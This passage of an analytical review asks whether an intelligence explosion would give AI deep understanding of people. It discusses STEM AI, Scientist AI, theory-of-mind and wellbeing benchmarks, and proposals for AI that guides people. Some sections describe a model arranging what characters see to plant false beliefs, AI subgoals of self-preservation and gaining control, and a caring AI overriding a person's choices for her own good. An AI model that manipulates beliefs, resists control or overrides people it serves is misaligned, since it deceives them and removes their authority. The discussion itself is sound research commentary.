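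Hubinger made a more concrete proposal, STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to make sure that it was not modelling anything outside those subjects. Without complex models of human behaviour, it would be much less able to deceive people. Hubinger also thought that modelling agents such as humans makes a system more likely to become an agent itself.

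The obvious objection to AI that does not model people is that it would be less useful. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that it is hard to tell a machine what to do in a complicated situation without drawing on human preferences, and that modelling people may be the best way to perform well at some tasks. Hubinger agrees that STEM AI, which would work only on technical problems, could be useful for far fewer things. But he thinks its work on problems such as protein folding could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. He is more troubled that STEM AI could not help with alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, because its safety depends on not thinking about people at all.

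The loss of usefulness may not matter much for an intelligence explosion. Much of AI research is mathematics, programming and engineering, which STEM AI could in principle do. Hubinger himself warns that STEM AI's inventions could make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any more likely to be aligned. If he is right, an AI that knew nothing about people could still help bring about an explosion, and could make it more dangerous.

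Another reply is that the system would learn to understand people anyway. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever designed it, and a transit system is for human passengers from the start. Human supervision adds more information. If people grade each step of an AI's reasoning as well as its answers, it learns something from the grades about how people think. If a very capable STEM AI had goals of its own that people could obstruct, it would also have a reason to study people.

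These replies are less convincing for more capable systems. Detecting traces of the puzzle-setter's habits takes much less understanding than knowing why Ruth wants to leave her job, so a system could probably do a lot of technical work before it learned much about people. A system far beyond human ability, with access to the outside world, is less likely to stay ignorant of them. This again makes understanding people a likely result of an intelligence explosion, but gives little reason to think that the explosion requires it.

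### Scientist AI

The "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in a 2025 paper does not leave people out, because it would explain human behaviour. They want to avoid giving AI goals or having it imitate people, so their system would answer questions with probabilities instead. They argue that a system can model agents, including humans, without being an agent.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the design. Developers would mark most of the training text as claims that someone made in a certain setting. If Ruth wrote that the firm passed her over, the training data would record as fact only that she wrote it, and the system would assign a probability to whether the firm did pass her over. The system would also predict other agents' plans and deceptions. *An AI that Predicts but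 has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes using the system to block harmful actions by other AI.

That job seems to require knowing a lot about people, since many harms depend on how people will react. The 2025 paper also warns that someone could misuse Scientist AI to write tailored propaganda or model how voters behave, and a system that knew nothing about people could do neither. So one of the most developed plans for safer advanced AI relies on understanding people, and its safety case depends on the AI having that understanding without any goal of influencing them.

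The plan is still mostly theory. The 2026 paper proves that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous because of hidden goals. It specifies what marking up the text must achieve but gives no finished method for doing it. It also does not cover misuse or honest mistakes, including mistakes about people.

### Learning without human text

Most of the AI that now speeds up AI research consists of language models trained on human writing. Nobody has yet shown that an AI can become a good general researcher without such writing, so the argument from origin has not been properly tested.

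David Silver, who was central to several of Google DeepMind's game-playing systems, has founded a company called Ineffable Intelligence to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he regards language models as fundamentally limited because they depend on human knowledge. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that investors put $1.1 billion into the company's first funding round. The investment shows confidence in Silver but is not yet evidence that the method will work.

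AlphaZero, which Silver worked on, set a precedent by becoming superhuman at chess and Go through playing against itself, without studying human games. But most research doesn't produce results as clear as a win or a loss for an AI to learn from. Silver also wants his systems to keep learning from their surroundings for months or years. If those surroundings included people who affected the rewards, learning to predict those people would help the systems earn more reward. Silver could then show that AI can become superhuman without first learning from human writing, and still end up with AI that understands people because it has had to deal with them.

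## Does skill at AI research bring an understanding of people?

Whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI with superhuman understanding of people depends on whether that understanding tracks (in Chalmers's sense) research skill. In tests, language models already do well on theory of mind, at least in written stories. They predict behaviour with mixed success, and they are weakest at estimating how satisfied people are with their lives. Researchers know much less about whether any of these abilities improves because a model gets better at research.

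### Theory of mind

Psychologists often test theory of mind with false-belief tasks. In one, a character finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Anyone who can separate the character's beliefs from the facts will say she expects chocolate.

In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), Michal Kosinski gave eleven language models 40 such tasks. According to a review, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the tasks by hand so that models could not just recall published ones. To pass a task, a model had to get eight stories right: one with a false belief, three close variants in which the belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model guessing between two answers for each story would pass about once in 256 tries. The older models passed no tasks, two models from late 2022 and early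 2023 passed 20%, and GPT-4 passed 75%, about the level of six-year-old children. Because one wrong answer fails the whole task, GPT-4 may have been right on about 96% of the individual stories.

This success was fragile. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made the bag transparent so that the character could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often answered as if she could not. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the stories a little at a time to find out why. They concluded that models often fail to make the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This failure shows a gap in knowledge about containers as much as about minds.

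People make similar mistakes. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave altered stories of this kind to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. In the main part of the study, GPT-4 matched or beat people at understanding false beliefs, hints, irony and misdirection, but did worse at recognising a faux pas. In one story, Lisa calls some curtains horrible, not knowing that her friend Jill has just bought them. GPT-4 could tell that the remark would hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually answered that it couldn't tell from the story. When asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, it was right every time. Its low score came from cautious answers, not from an inability to work out what Lisa knew.

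Newer tests require models to act on their theory of mind. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models goals such as making a character named Olivia believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it isn't. The model could only move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, not talk to Olivia. It might put the clock in the cupboard while she watched, send her out, and then remove the clock. Harder tasks involved what one character believes about another's beliefs, or combined up to three goals that had to be met at once.

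The researchers set 600 tasks, 120 in each of five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception. Forty people recruited online did 15 tasks each with a click-and-drag display, after passing two easy screening tasks. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, though its performance varied more between settings than theirs did. Because the screening removed people who could not manage the basics, the result is slightly stronger for GPT-5. The comparison is not exact, however, because the models worked with text commands and the people with pictures.

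People and models both found it harder to create false beliefs than true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high for false-belief goals as for true-belief goals. Slater and colleagues see this as good news for safety, but GPT-5's results still show that a model can plan what other characters see in order to control what they believe. Ruth's assistant could use the same skill without arguing with her. Moving her manager's email about the promotion to the top of her inbox would correct her belief that the firm had passed her over, while burying the email would preserve it.

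Some psychologists think such tests measure the wrong thing. *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) reports that Geoff Bird of Oxford urged AI researchers to abandon inadequate benchmarks. He argued that the core of theory of mind is judging how a particular person's traits carry over from one context to another. By that standard, Olivia and her clock are a poor test, because any character in her place would believe the same thing. Understanding Ruth would include knowing that she plays down bad news at work but exaggerates it to her sister.

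### Behaviour and emotion

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model built to predict human behaviour. The researchers made it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on records of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made more than ten million choices. They then tested it on participants whose choices they had left out of the training data.

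Binz and colleagues scored each model by the probability it gave to the choice a person made. Converted from their logarithmic measure, the typical probability was about 64% for Centaur, 57% for specialised cognitive models and 56% for the original Llama. Psychologists had designed each specialised model for a particular kind of experiment, yet Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. Centaur also predicted people's choices on logical reasoning problems better than the original Llama did, although the researchers had excluded such problems from its training.

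The original Llama came close to the specialised models without any training aimed at predicting choices, so a model can learn a good deal about behaviour from text alone. But the gain from 56% to 64% came from about five days of training on human choices, not from making the model better at research. The study tested Centaur against psychologists' theories, so it doesn't show whether Centaur would beat a perceptive person at predicting someone else's decisions.

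Ordinary language models do less well at predicting how a whole group will answer. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on questions from 20 datasets, covering moral dilemmas, economic choices, personality tests and opinion surveys. A perfect prediction scores 100, and treating every answer as equally likely scores 0. For example, if 80% of people would divert a runaway train, a model that predicts 70% is off by 10 points. An even split is off by 30, so the model has removed two thirds of the error and scores about 67.

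The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten did worse than predicting an even split. Models had particular trouble with religious and ideological groups. Hu and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions improved their predictions where most people agree but worsened them where people are divided, which matters for an AI adviser because Ruth may belong to the minority.

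Language models look much better on emotional intelligence tests. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests, ten times each. In one question, Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor has left, and the model must choose whether he is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness.

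| Test | What it asks | Human average | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | What would help someone in a distressing situation | 52% | 78% |
| STEU | Which emotion a situation would cause, or what caused an emotion | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Which two emotions a person is feeling | 67% | 85% |
| GECo Regulation | How to handle one's own emotions at work | 56% | 86% |
| GECo Management | How to respond to someone else's emotions at work | 45% | 75% |

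Overall, the models averaged 81% and the people 56%. The human figures came from earlier studies of between 112 and 200 people, most of them students or paid online workers rather than professionals such as counsellors. A bigger problem is that the test designers relied on experts or on psychological theories of emotion and conflict to choose the right answers. A high score therefore shows that a model knows what psychologists recommend for people like Alfonso, but not that following the advice would make them feel better.

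*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to infer the motives of real individuals from small observations, such as a user asking for a rewrite and then rejecting it as too pretentious. The system looks for patterns and contradictions among these observations, draws conclusions about the user's motives, and repeats the process on those conclusions. On a scale from −3 to 3, its conclusions scored 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for an existing method. They scored lower than the existing method's for accuracy, at 1.30 compared with 1.72, so the extra depth may have made them less accurate.

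Zhao and colleagues then let the system observe 12 people's computer use for at least four days and suggest tasks it could do for them. Suggestions based on inferred motives were rated better at meeting people's underlying needs, and were just as useful in the short term. This is closer to understanding Ruth than anything in the other tests, but the study is small. A story about someone's motives can also seem deep and accurate without being true, as horoscopes often do.

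### Wellbeing

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, asked four language models to predict how people in the World Values Survey had rated their satisfaction with life. They gave the models details of 64,000 people in 64 countries, such as income, health, education and how free each person felt. The models' average error ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for ordinary regression, a much older statistical method.

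The regression had an advantage, since the researchers had fitted it to other people's answers in the same survey. But the models also gave too little weight to how free people felt, and three of the four gave too much to education. They missed most of the differences between countries. With personal circumstances accounted for, countries in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the United States, the reference country, to 1.0 above it, but the models kept nearly all of them within half a point. Their largest errors were about the least satisfied people, for whom a mistake could matter most.

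Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue that the models follow associations between words and don't grasp the underlying concepts. To test this, they gave models invented research linking life satisfaction to fictional things such as hearing unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion. In three of the four models, predictions for intermediate descriptions shifted smoothly with how closely the wording resembled either extreme. This shows that wording influences the predictions. It is weaker evidence that the models lack concepts, because a person who knew nothing else about unicorn voices might guess the same way.

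Those models were small even for their time. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, tested six newer ones on data from 93,901 people in 66 countries. All six correctly predicted that people with higher incomes are more satisfied on average, though they somewhat overstated the difference. They also reproduced the greater variation in satisfaction among people with low incomes. But within income groups, their predictions varied much too little from person to person, with a spread 24% to 60% smaller than in people's actual answers.

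Even good forecasts would show some of that shrinkage. If people's profiles explain only some of the differences in their satisfaction, the best guesses will stay closer to the average than the true answers do. GPT-5.6 Luna's guesses had about 40% of the real spread, which would be ideal if the profiles explained 16% of the variation. The shrinkage therefore doesn't prove that the model predicts badly, but it does make the model a poor guide to how many people are miserable. Powdthavee found that the models often got the number of very dissatisfied people wrong.

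The amount of information also matters. *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness* used social media posts to predict how happy people said they were and how meaningful they found their lives. The correlations were only about 0.2 to 0.3, and for happiness, income and education alone did almost as well as the posts. Models can do much better when people talk freely about themselves. *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (2026) reports correlations of up to 0.8 with a standard wellbeing questionnaire on the most informative transcripts, although the models systematically underestimated the scores.

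In Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues' *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans read pairs of life stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model could achieve this just by knowing the majority view, without understanding people better than they understand each other. If 70% of people prefer one life, a model that always picks it will match a random person 70% of the time, while two random people will agree only 58% of the time. The people in the study were also choosing for themselves, not predicting anyone else's choice.

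Wellbeing is the hardest of the three abilities to score, because researchers mostly have to rely on what people report about their own lives. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), GPT-4.1 read comments from 9,977 baseball fans and predicted how they had rated their day at the game. Two thirds of its predictions were within one point of the fan's rating, but the paper also discusses whether an exact match is the right goal. If a fan complains at length and then gives a 10, the 10 may not be a better record of her day than the complaints are.

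Ruth's decision would be hard to judge even years later. She might regret nursing in five years, which would be some evidence that she chose badly, but people also get used to their lives and find reasons to be glad of them. The survey studies can't show whether she would have been happier at the firm, because they compare people in different circumstances and don't follow one person through a change. Powdthavee notes earlier evidence that realistic simulated answers are only weakly related to accurate predictions of what an intervention will do, and advice to Ruth would depend on such predictions.

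### Whether the scores rise together

When language models improved mainly by growing larger, their social abilities improved too. The pass rate in Kosinski's tests went from zero to 75%, and Hu and colleagues found that larger models in the same family generally predicted people better. But larger models are better at most things, so this doesn't show that research skill in particular brings an understanding of people.

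Hu and colleagues also compared eight models' SimBench scores with their scores on other tests. The correlation was 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, and 0.86 with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It was 0.71 with Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answers they prefer, and only 0.48 with AIME, a mathematics competition. None of the tests measured coding.

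This could mean that predicting people depends more on broad knowledge than on the mathematical skill that helps with AI research. But eight models are too few to be confident. The 95% interval for the correlation is about −0.3 to 0.9 for mathematics and about 0.7 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro, so the true correlations might be equal.

Hu and colleagues also found with SimBench that letting models reason for longer before answering did not improve their predictions of human behaviour, though it usually helps with mathematics and programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.5 with extra reasoning and 40.8 without it.

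Newer models do not always do better on theory of mind either. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 11,117 questions from nine benchmarks. GPT-3.5, from 2023, scored 71.6%, and GPT-5.6 Luna, from 2026, scored 70.9%. Luna scored higher on a benchmark about people's beliefs about other people's beliefs (64.9% to 55.8%), but lower on several others. The models had to reply with only an answer's label, which may have understated Luna's ability. GPT-5 did much better than the older Claude Haiku models in the tests by Slater and colleagues, which required models to plan and act.

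The evidence so far therefore suggests a loose connection that depends on the test. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) examines whether a model's theory-of-mind score predicts how well it understands implied meanings, and whether that score is a better predictor than the model's general language ability. The same design, with AI research tasks in place of implied meanings, could show whether research skill and social understanding are connected beyond general ability. A more direct experiment would train a copy of a model only on AI research and compare its social scores before and after.

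Centaur is roughly that experiment in reverse. After training on human choices, it kept its performance on standard machine-learning benchmarks and improved on some. So a model can get considerably better at predicting people while its other abilities change little. It may also be possible for a model to improve at AI research without getting much better at predicting people.

### Reed's argument

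Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives a reason to expect research skill to improve faster than other abilities. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed argues that AI researchers improving AI inside a data centre would raise its test scores without giving it the abilities the tests are supposed to measure.

Reed claims that AI gets good at what it has the chance to practise. He notes that language models could beat law graduates on the bar exam when they were nowhere near able to work as lawyers and still lost at tic-tac-toe. He also describes a company that builds practice environments for AI, where an engineer may spend a week correcting a single weakness in a leading model. Reed thinks developers would not need to work this way if skill in one field spread easily to others.

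Practice requires data, and Reed argues that AI companies lack the right kind for most tasks. The internet is full of descriptions and advice but has few records of people carrying out a task step by step. Programming is the main exception, because the code is itself the work. For most other jobs, he compares training on text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

Some people expect better algorithms to solve this by learning more from less data, but Reed argues that even a huge improvement is useless without relevant data. He does not think simulated data would fill the gap, partly because an isolated AI could not check whether its simulations were right. He points out that even in programming, maintainers of real software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept on the SWE-Bench benchmark.

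Reed's other objection to simulation goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Information about what people want does not exist until they make choices about what they are offered, so no amount of intelligence could extract it from inside a data centre. Reed compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game. He plans for weeks, but the plan falls apart once other people start playing.

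An AI might instead know little about people when it is first used outside the data centre, but learn about them very fast. Reed answers that its designers could not tell a good general learning method from a bad one without varied, real problems to test them on. He concludes that superintelligence would have to come through slow and expensive use of AI across the economy. He calls one of his main claims about missing data partly a guess.

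If Reed is right, an explosion limited to research skill could happen without AI getting much better at understanding people. That could still count as an intelligence explosion under Chan's definition, but not under Good's.

The argument is least convincing for theory of mind. GPT-4 passed most of Kosinski's tasks because predicting human writing had already given it plenty of practice with what people believe. Written conversation is also like code in that the text is the activity itself, whereas chess commentary only describes a game. When Ruth sends a colleague an angry email and his reply calms her down, the messages are the interaction. A model trained on such exchanges could learn a lot about persuasion and comfort from text alone.

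Another reply is that AI already has the sort of contact with people that Reed says it needs. Every day, vast numbers of people tell chatbots what they want, reject their drafts and change their minds halfway through. By his account, this contact should make models better at learning people's preferences, at least for the tasks they use chatbots for.

But the feedback AI companies can easily collect from these conversations is approval, such as a good rating or a decision to keep chatting, and approval is a poor measure of wellbeing. Zhao and colleagues cite research showing that recommender systems can leave users significantly worse off when designers optimise them for clicks, viewing time or likes. They also describe an "inversion problem", in which a system models what people do but not the state of mind behind it. If Ruth asks a chatbot whether she should resign, gets a warm, encouraging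 answer and rates it highly, the company will record a success, whatever happens to her afterwards.

Companies could do better by asking people months or years later how their decisions had turned out. Binz and colleagues showed that a model can gain a lot from fairly brief training on the right records. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that a model's predictions improved when they gave it findings from poorly represented countries, although a significant gap remained. Follow-up surveys would still depend on people's own reports, and faster AI research would not shorten the wait. Ruth can't say how two years of nursing have suited her until two years have passed.

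## The view that a wiser AI should guide people

Present models may not stay poor judges of how people's lives are going. If an AI came to know Ruth's mind and prospects better than she does, someone could argue in four steps that it should guide her and everyone else:

1. An AI far more capable than people would model human thinking accurately.
2. It would find systematic errors in that thinking, meaning errors that lean the same way again and again instead of cancelling out.
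3. The better judge of a question should have the greater say in it.
4. So the AI should guide people.

The first two steps are predictions about what a very capable AI would know. The conclusion also depends on the moral claim that the better judge should have more say. People sometimes accept this claim, as when passengers let the pilot land the plane. But the passengers chose where to fly, and many philosophers deny that knowing more gives anyone a right to decide for others.

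"Guide" can mean anything from advising people to overriding them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the questions of when, if ever, an AI may resist people's stated wishes for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing.

A prediction that AI will take the lead does not show that it should. An AI might take charge because its goals favoured doing so and nobody could stop it, or because people found its advice so useful that they stopped checking it. AI might also never guide people, even if it should, because its makers build it only to answer questions.

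### How flawed human thinking is

Psychologists have documented many systematic errors in judgment, including one called anchoring. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with a wheel of fortune they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then what the percentage was. The median answer was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65.

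In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When told that one would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths: 400 people would die for certain, or there was a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In that group, 78% chose the gamble.

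Training doesn't reliably protect people from such mistakes. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 staff and students at Harvard Medical School how likely a person who tests positive for a disease is to have it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. If the test never misses a case, testing 1,000 people will produce about one true positive and 50 false ones, so the chance is about 2%. Eleven of the 60 gave that answer, and almost half said 95%.

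So a capable AI would find systematic errors in human thinking, but finding an error does not always reveal the right answer. The medical question has a right answer that anyone can calculate. In the question about the 600 people, wording affects what people choose, but no calculation settles whether they should be cautious or gamble. Similarly, Ruth might want to resign when a friend calls her six years at the firm wasted, and want to stay when her husband calls them experience. An AI could spot the inconsistency without learning which choice is better for her.

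Another reply is that many apparent errors come from using limited time and memory well. Lieder (2020) defines rationality as using the strategies that make the best use of the mind's limited resources. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, argue that models based on this idea can reconcile people's most impressive mental skills with their apparent irrationality.

Anchoring illustrates this. Suppose Ruth wants to estimate what she would spend each month as a student. The true figure is £1,500, but she starts from the £1,900 she spends now. Each minute of thought removes a quarter of her remaining error. Every pound of error costs her a pound, and a minute of her evening is worth £20. The first minute removes £100 of error, but the seventh would remove only £18, so she should stop after six, with her estimate still £71 too high. If she had started from a friend's figure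 of £1,100, she would have stopped £71 too low. The two estimates differ by £142 because of where she started, even though she used her time as well as she could in both cases.

If a minute of thinking cost an AI 2p, it would be worth continuing until the error was below 8p. The AI could correctly tell Ruth that her estimate was wrong, but it would be a mistake to conclude that she reasons badly, because thinking costs her much more than it costs the AI.

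This defence has limits. A psychologist who is free to assume how much time and effort thinking takes could make almost any behaviour look like a sensible way to save effort, so the analysis is convincing only with independent evidence for those assumptions. A strategy that usually works can also fail badly in unusual conditions. For example, starting from a number that someone has just mentioned makes sense when the number is informative, but not when it comes from a rigged wheel. An error of £71 also matters if Ruth's decision depends on a difference of £50, however reasonably she arrived at it.

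An AI would therefore find many human answers it could improve, but fewer faulty methods than the classic experiments suggest. Often it could help by doing thinking that takes it little effort and leaving the decision to people. When Leda Cosmides and John Tooby reworded the medical problem to use counts of people, about three quarters of the students tested answered correctly.

### Whether moral beliefs survive scrutiny

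An AI might also find fault with what people value. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) examine how AI might respond to evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that the evolutionary origins of people's moral beliefs undermine the justification for those beliefs.

Dale and Saad illustrate the reasoning with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that she was given a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief could still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced it either way. Debunkers argue that natural selection works like the pill, because parents who feel a special duty to their children tend to leave more descendants whether or not the duty is real.

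Some of these arguments challenge only particular values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines the case for selfishness but not the case for universal benevolence, and François Jaquet targets the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Joyce and Sharon Street challenge whole domains, such as morality. Dale and Saad think these broader arguments are arguably the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up so many beliefs.

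If an AI accepted a broad debunking argument, it might regard Ruth's wish to help patients as no better founded than her guess about student living costs. But such an argument would also weaken the case for letting the AI guide her, because the idea that the better judge should have the greater say is itself a value judgement that evolved creatures came up with. Dale and Saad make a similar point about engineers who give up on human values and tell an AI to follow the true moral theory instead. Choosing that instruction also requires a value judgement, which the same argument would undermine.

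A narrower argument could leave the AI with some values to act on. If the AI accepted universal benevolence and rejected partiality, it might tell Ruth to give her savings to strangers instead of spending them on her training. It would then be taking a side in an old philosophical dispute, and its ability to predict Ruth would not show that it was right.

Dale and Saad mainly worry that an AI might change its values in response to these arguments whether or not they are sound. Suppose developers train it to see favouritism towards one's own species as a product of tribal instincts. It might then reason the same way about people's concern for their friends and family. It might also question the values its developers gave it, because it would know that they too are products of evolution and that people often influence one another in ways unrelated to truth. Withholding the arguments would probably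 fail, because a capable AI could work them out for itself and might even take their omission as evidence that they were strong.

Dale and Saad recommend that developers err towards AI that changes its values too little. A bad response to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while a good response would not make an already dangerous AI safe. They suggest a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. They propose testing the members with fabricated evidence that evolution produced the belief that early death is bad, without regard to moral truth. The members would then vote on whether to kill a hypothetical person in return for a slightly larger budget. Under a unanimity rule, one vote against would block the proposal. The parliament suits cases where waiting is safe, but they note that it is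 much less appealing in combat or on a motorway.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel bases his case for a guiding AI on the danger that people pose to one another. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he argues that nobody can realistically halt technology, that small groups can do more and more damage with it, and that people are losing the ability to monitor it. He proposes a temporary guardian that would prevent disasters while people worked out how to create a much more powerful AI safely. His article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considers a version that would permanently hold back the Singularity, roughly the upheaval an intelligence explosion would bring.

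The nanny would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes. That gap is too small to meet Chalmers's threshold for superintelligence, but Goertzel's description of the nanny as only somewhat above human level still seems an understatement. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control vast numbers of robots. Goertzel also gives it a list of goals, each of which would pose a difficult problem for its builders.

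| Goal | Problem for the builders |
|---|---|
| Avoid changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence | Keeping a system cleverer than they are within fixed limits |
| Help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity | Stating what counts as each in a form the AI can act on |
| Prevent technologies that would threaten its other goals | Getting it to distinguish dangerous research from harmless research |
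| Avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about them | Getting it to predict the informed opinions of billions of people |
| Stay open to suggestions that it has misread its goals | Getting it to accept correction from less intelligent people |
| Hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | Getting it to recognise a successor that people could trust |

Goertzel admits that the idea is "odious", but compares it to government, which he also dislikes but thinks necessary. The nanny would be acting paternalistically if it stopped a laboratory's staff from taking a drug that endangered only themselves, but not if it stopped them from releasing a deadly virus, because that would protect other people. The limit on unpopular actions offers minorities little protection, because it applies only when a strong majority is opposed. If that means two thirds, the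 nanny could do something that 60% of the world's people opposed.

The main objection comes from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argue in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) that building a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems involved in building fully safe AI. Goertzel disagrees because he thinks an AI's goals are much harder to keep stable when it repeatedly redesigns itself, which the nanny would not do. That difference is real, but it removes only one of the problems. The nanny would still need well-specified goals, a willingness to accept correction and a way to recognise a safe successor. The last is especially difficult because the nanny is supposed to give people time to find out what a safe successor would be like, yet it would have to decide in the meantime which research on that question to allow.

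Goertzel also assumed that designers could write the nanny's goals in explicitly. He acknowledged that this might be harder in a poorly understood system modelled closely on the brain. Today's leading models are large trained networks that their developers only partly understand. Although they are not copies of the brain, by his reasoning it has probably become harder since 2011 to write in an AI's goals explicitly.

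Goertzel concedes that specifying the nanny's goals is a hard problem with no perfect solution, and he recommends getting to know the nanny before giving it much power. He replies only "Oops" to the objection that someone might discover a fatal flaw just after the nanny was switched on, when nobody could undo the mistake.

### Hinton's maternal AI

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, expects AI to become more intelligent than people and wants it to care about them as a mother cares about her baby. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports the argument he made at a conference in Las Vegas. Hinton expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, so he doesn't want to rely on people dominating it. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being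 controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

Hinton repeated the proposal in Toronto. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes one of his slides, which described a maternal AI as wanting people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". He also argued that only AI of this kind could protect people from rogue AI. He contrasted it with an assistant, whom a person can fire, whereas "you can't fire your mother" (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

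In October 2026 he returned to the idea at a science festival in Tenerife. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he said that a superintelligence able to rewrite its own code should be designed not to want to remove its concern for people. A mother may wish she could sleep when her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer.

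This plausibly explains why an AI that already cared about people would go on caring. But developers would first have to make it care, and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* notes that researchers have no reliable way to do that.

Even if they found one, "control" would be a misleading word for the relationship, because maternal concern would make an AI attentive to people's needs without making it follow their orders. A baby's cry gets its mother out of bed, but she decides whether to feed it, change it or let it settle. When a toddler demands the scissors, she refuses. An AI that cared about Ruth in this way would respond to her distress on Thursday night, but it might well hold back her resignation letter for her own good.

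The analogy also leaves out that children grow up. A good mother gradually hands over decisions, and eventually her child may know more than she does. Ruth is already an adult, and she would never become as capable as a superintelligence. If authority depends on superior ability, the AI would never have a reason to stop treating her as a baby. A better model is the mother of a grown woman, who may be certain that her daughter is making a mistake and still help her act on her decision.

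Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, starts from the idea that care must be learned, so an AI must be a child before it can be a mother. In one of Balogh's small simulated worlds, thirsty people ask for water, and a network can help them or earn rewards from its own task. A "mother" network teaches the first network to score each action from 0 to 1. The worse the harm an action makes unavoidable, the lower its score. The first network may then choose only actions that score at least ½, or the highest-scoring ones if none does.

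Suppose the only water available is poisoned and the network has two turns left to help. Handing over the water scores 0. Working on its own task does no immediate harm but leaves too little time to help, so it scores 0.2. Replacing the water scores 1 and is the only action allowed. Balogh uses a veto because a large enough reward can outweigh a fixed penalty. For example, if the network lost 10 points for neglecting someone, it would still gain by neglecting them for a task that earned 11. In the main experiment, which also included a world where the network had to avoid harmful words, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

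However, Balogh decided in advance what counts as harm, and everyone in the simulation who asks for water needs it. The experiment therefore doesn't test what the network would do if people asked for something that was bad for them, when caring for them conflicts with obeying them. Balogh also has no general result on whether the network would choose to keep its veto, so Hinton's claim that a caring AI would not want to stop caring remains untested.

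### The Superwisdom thesis

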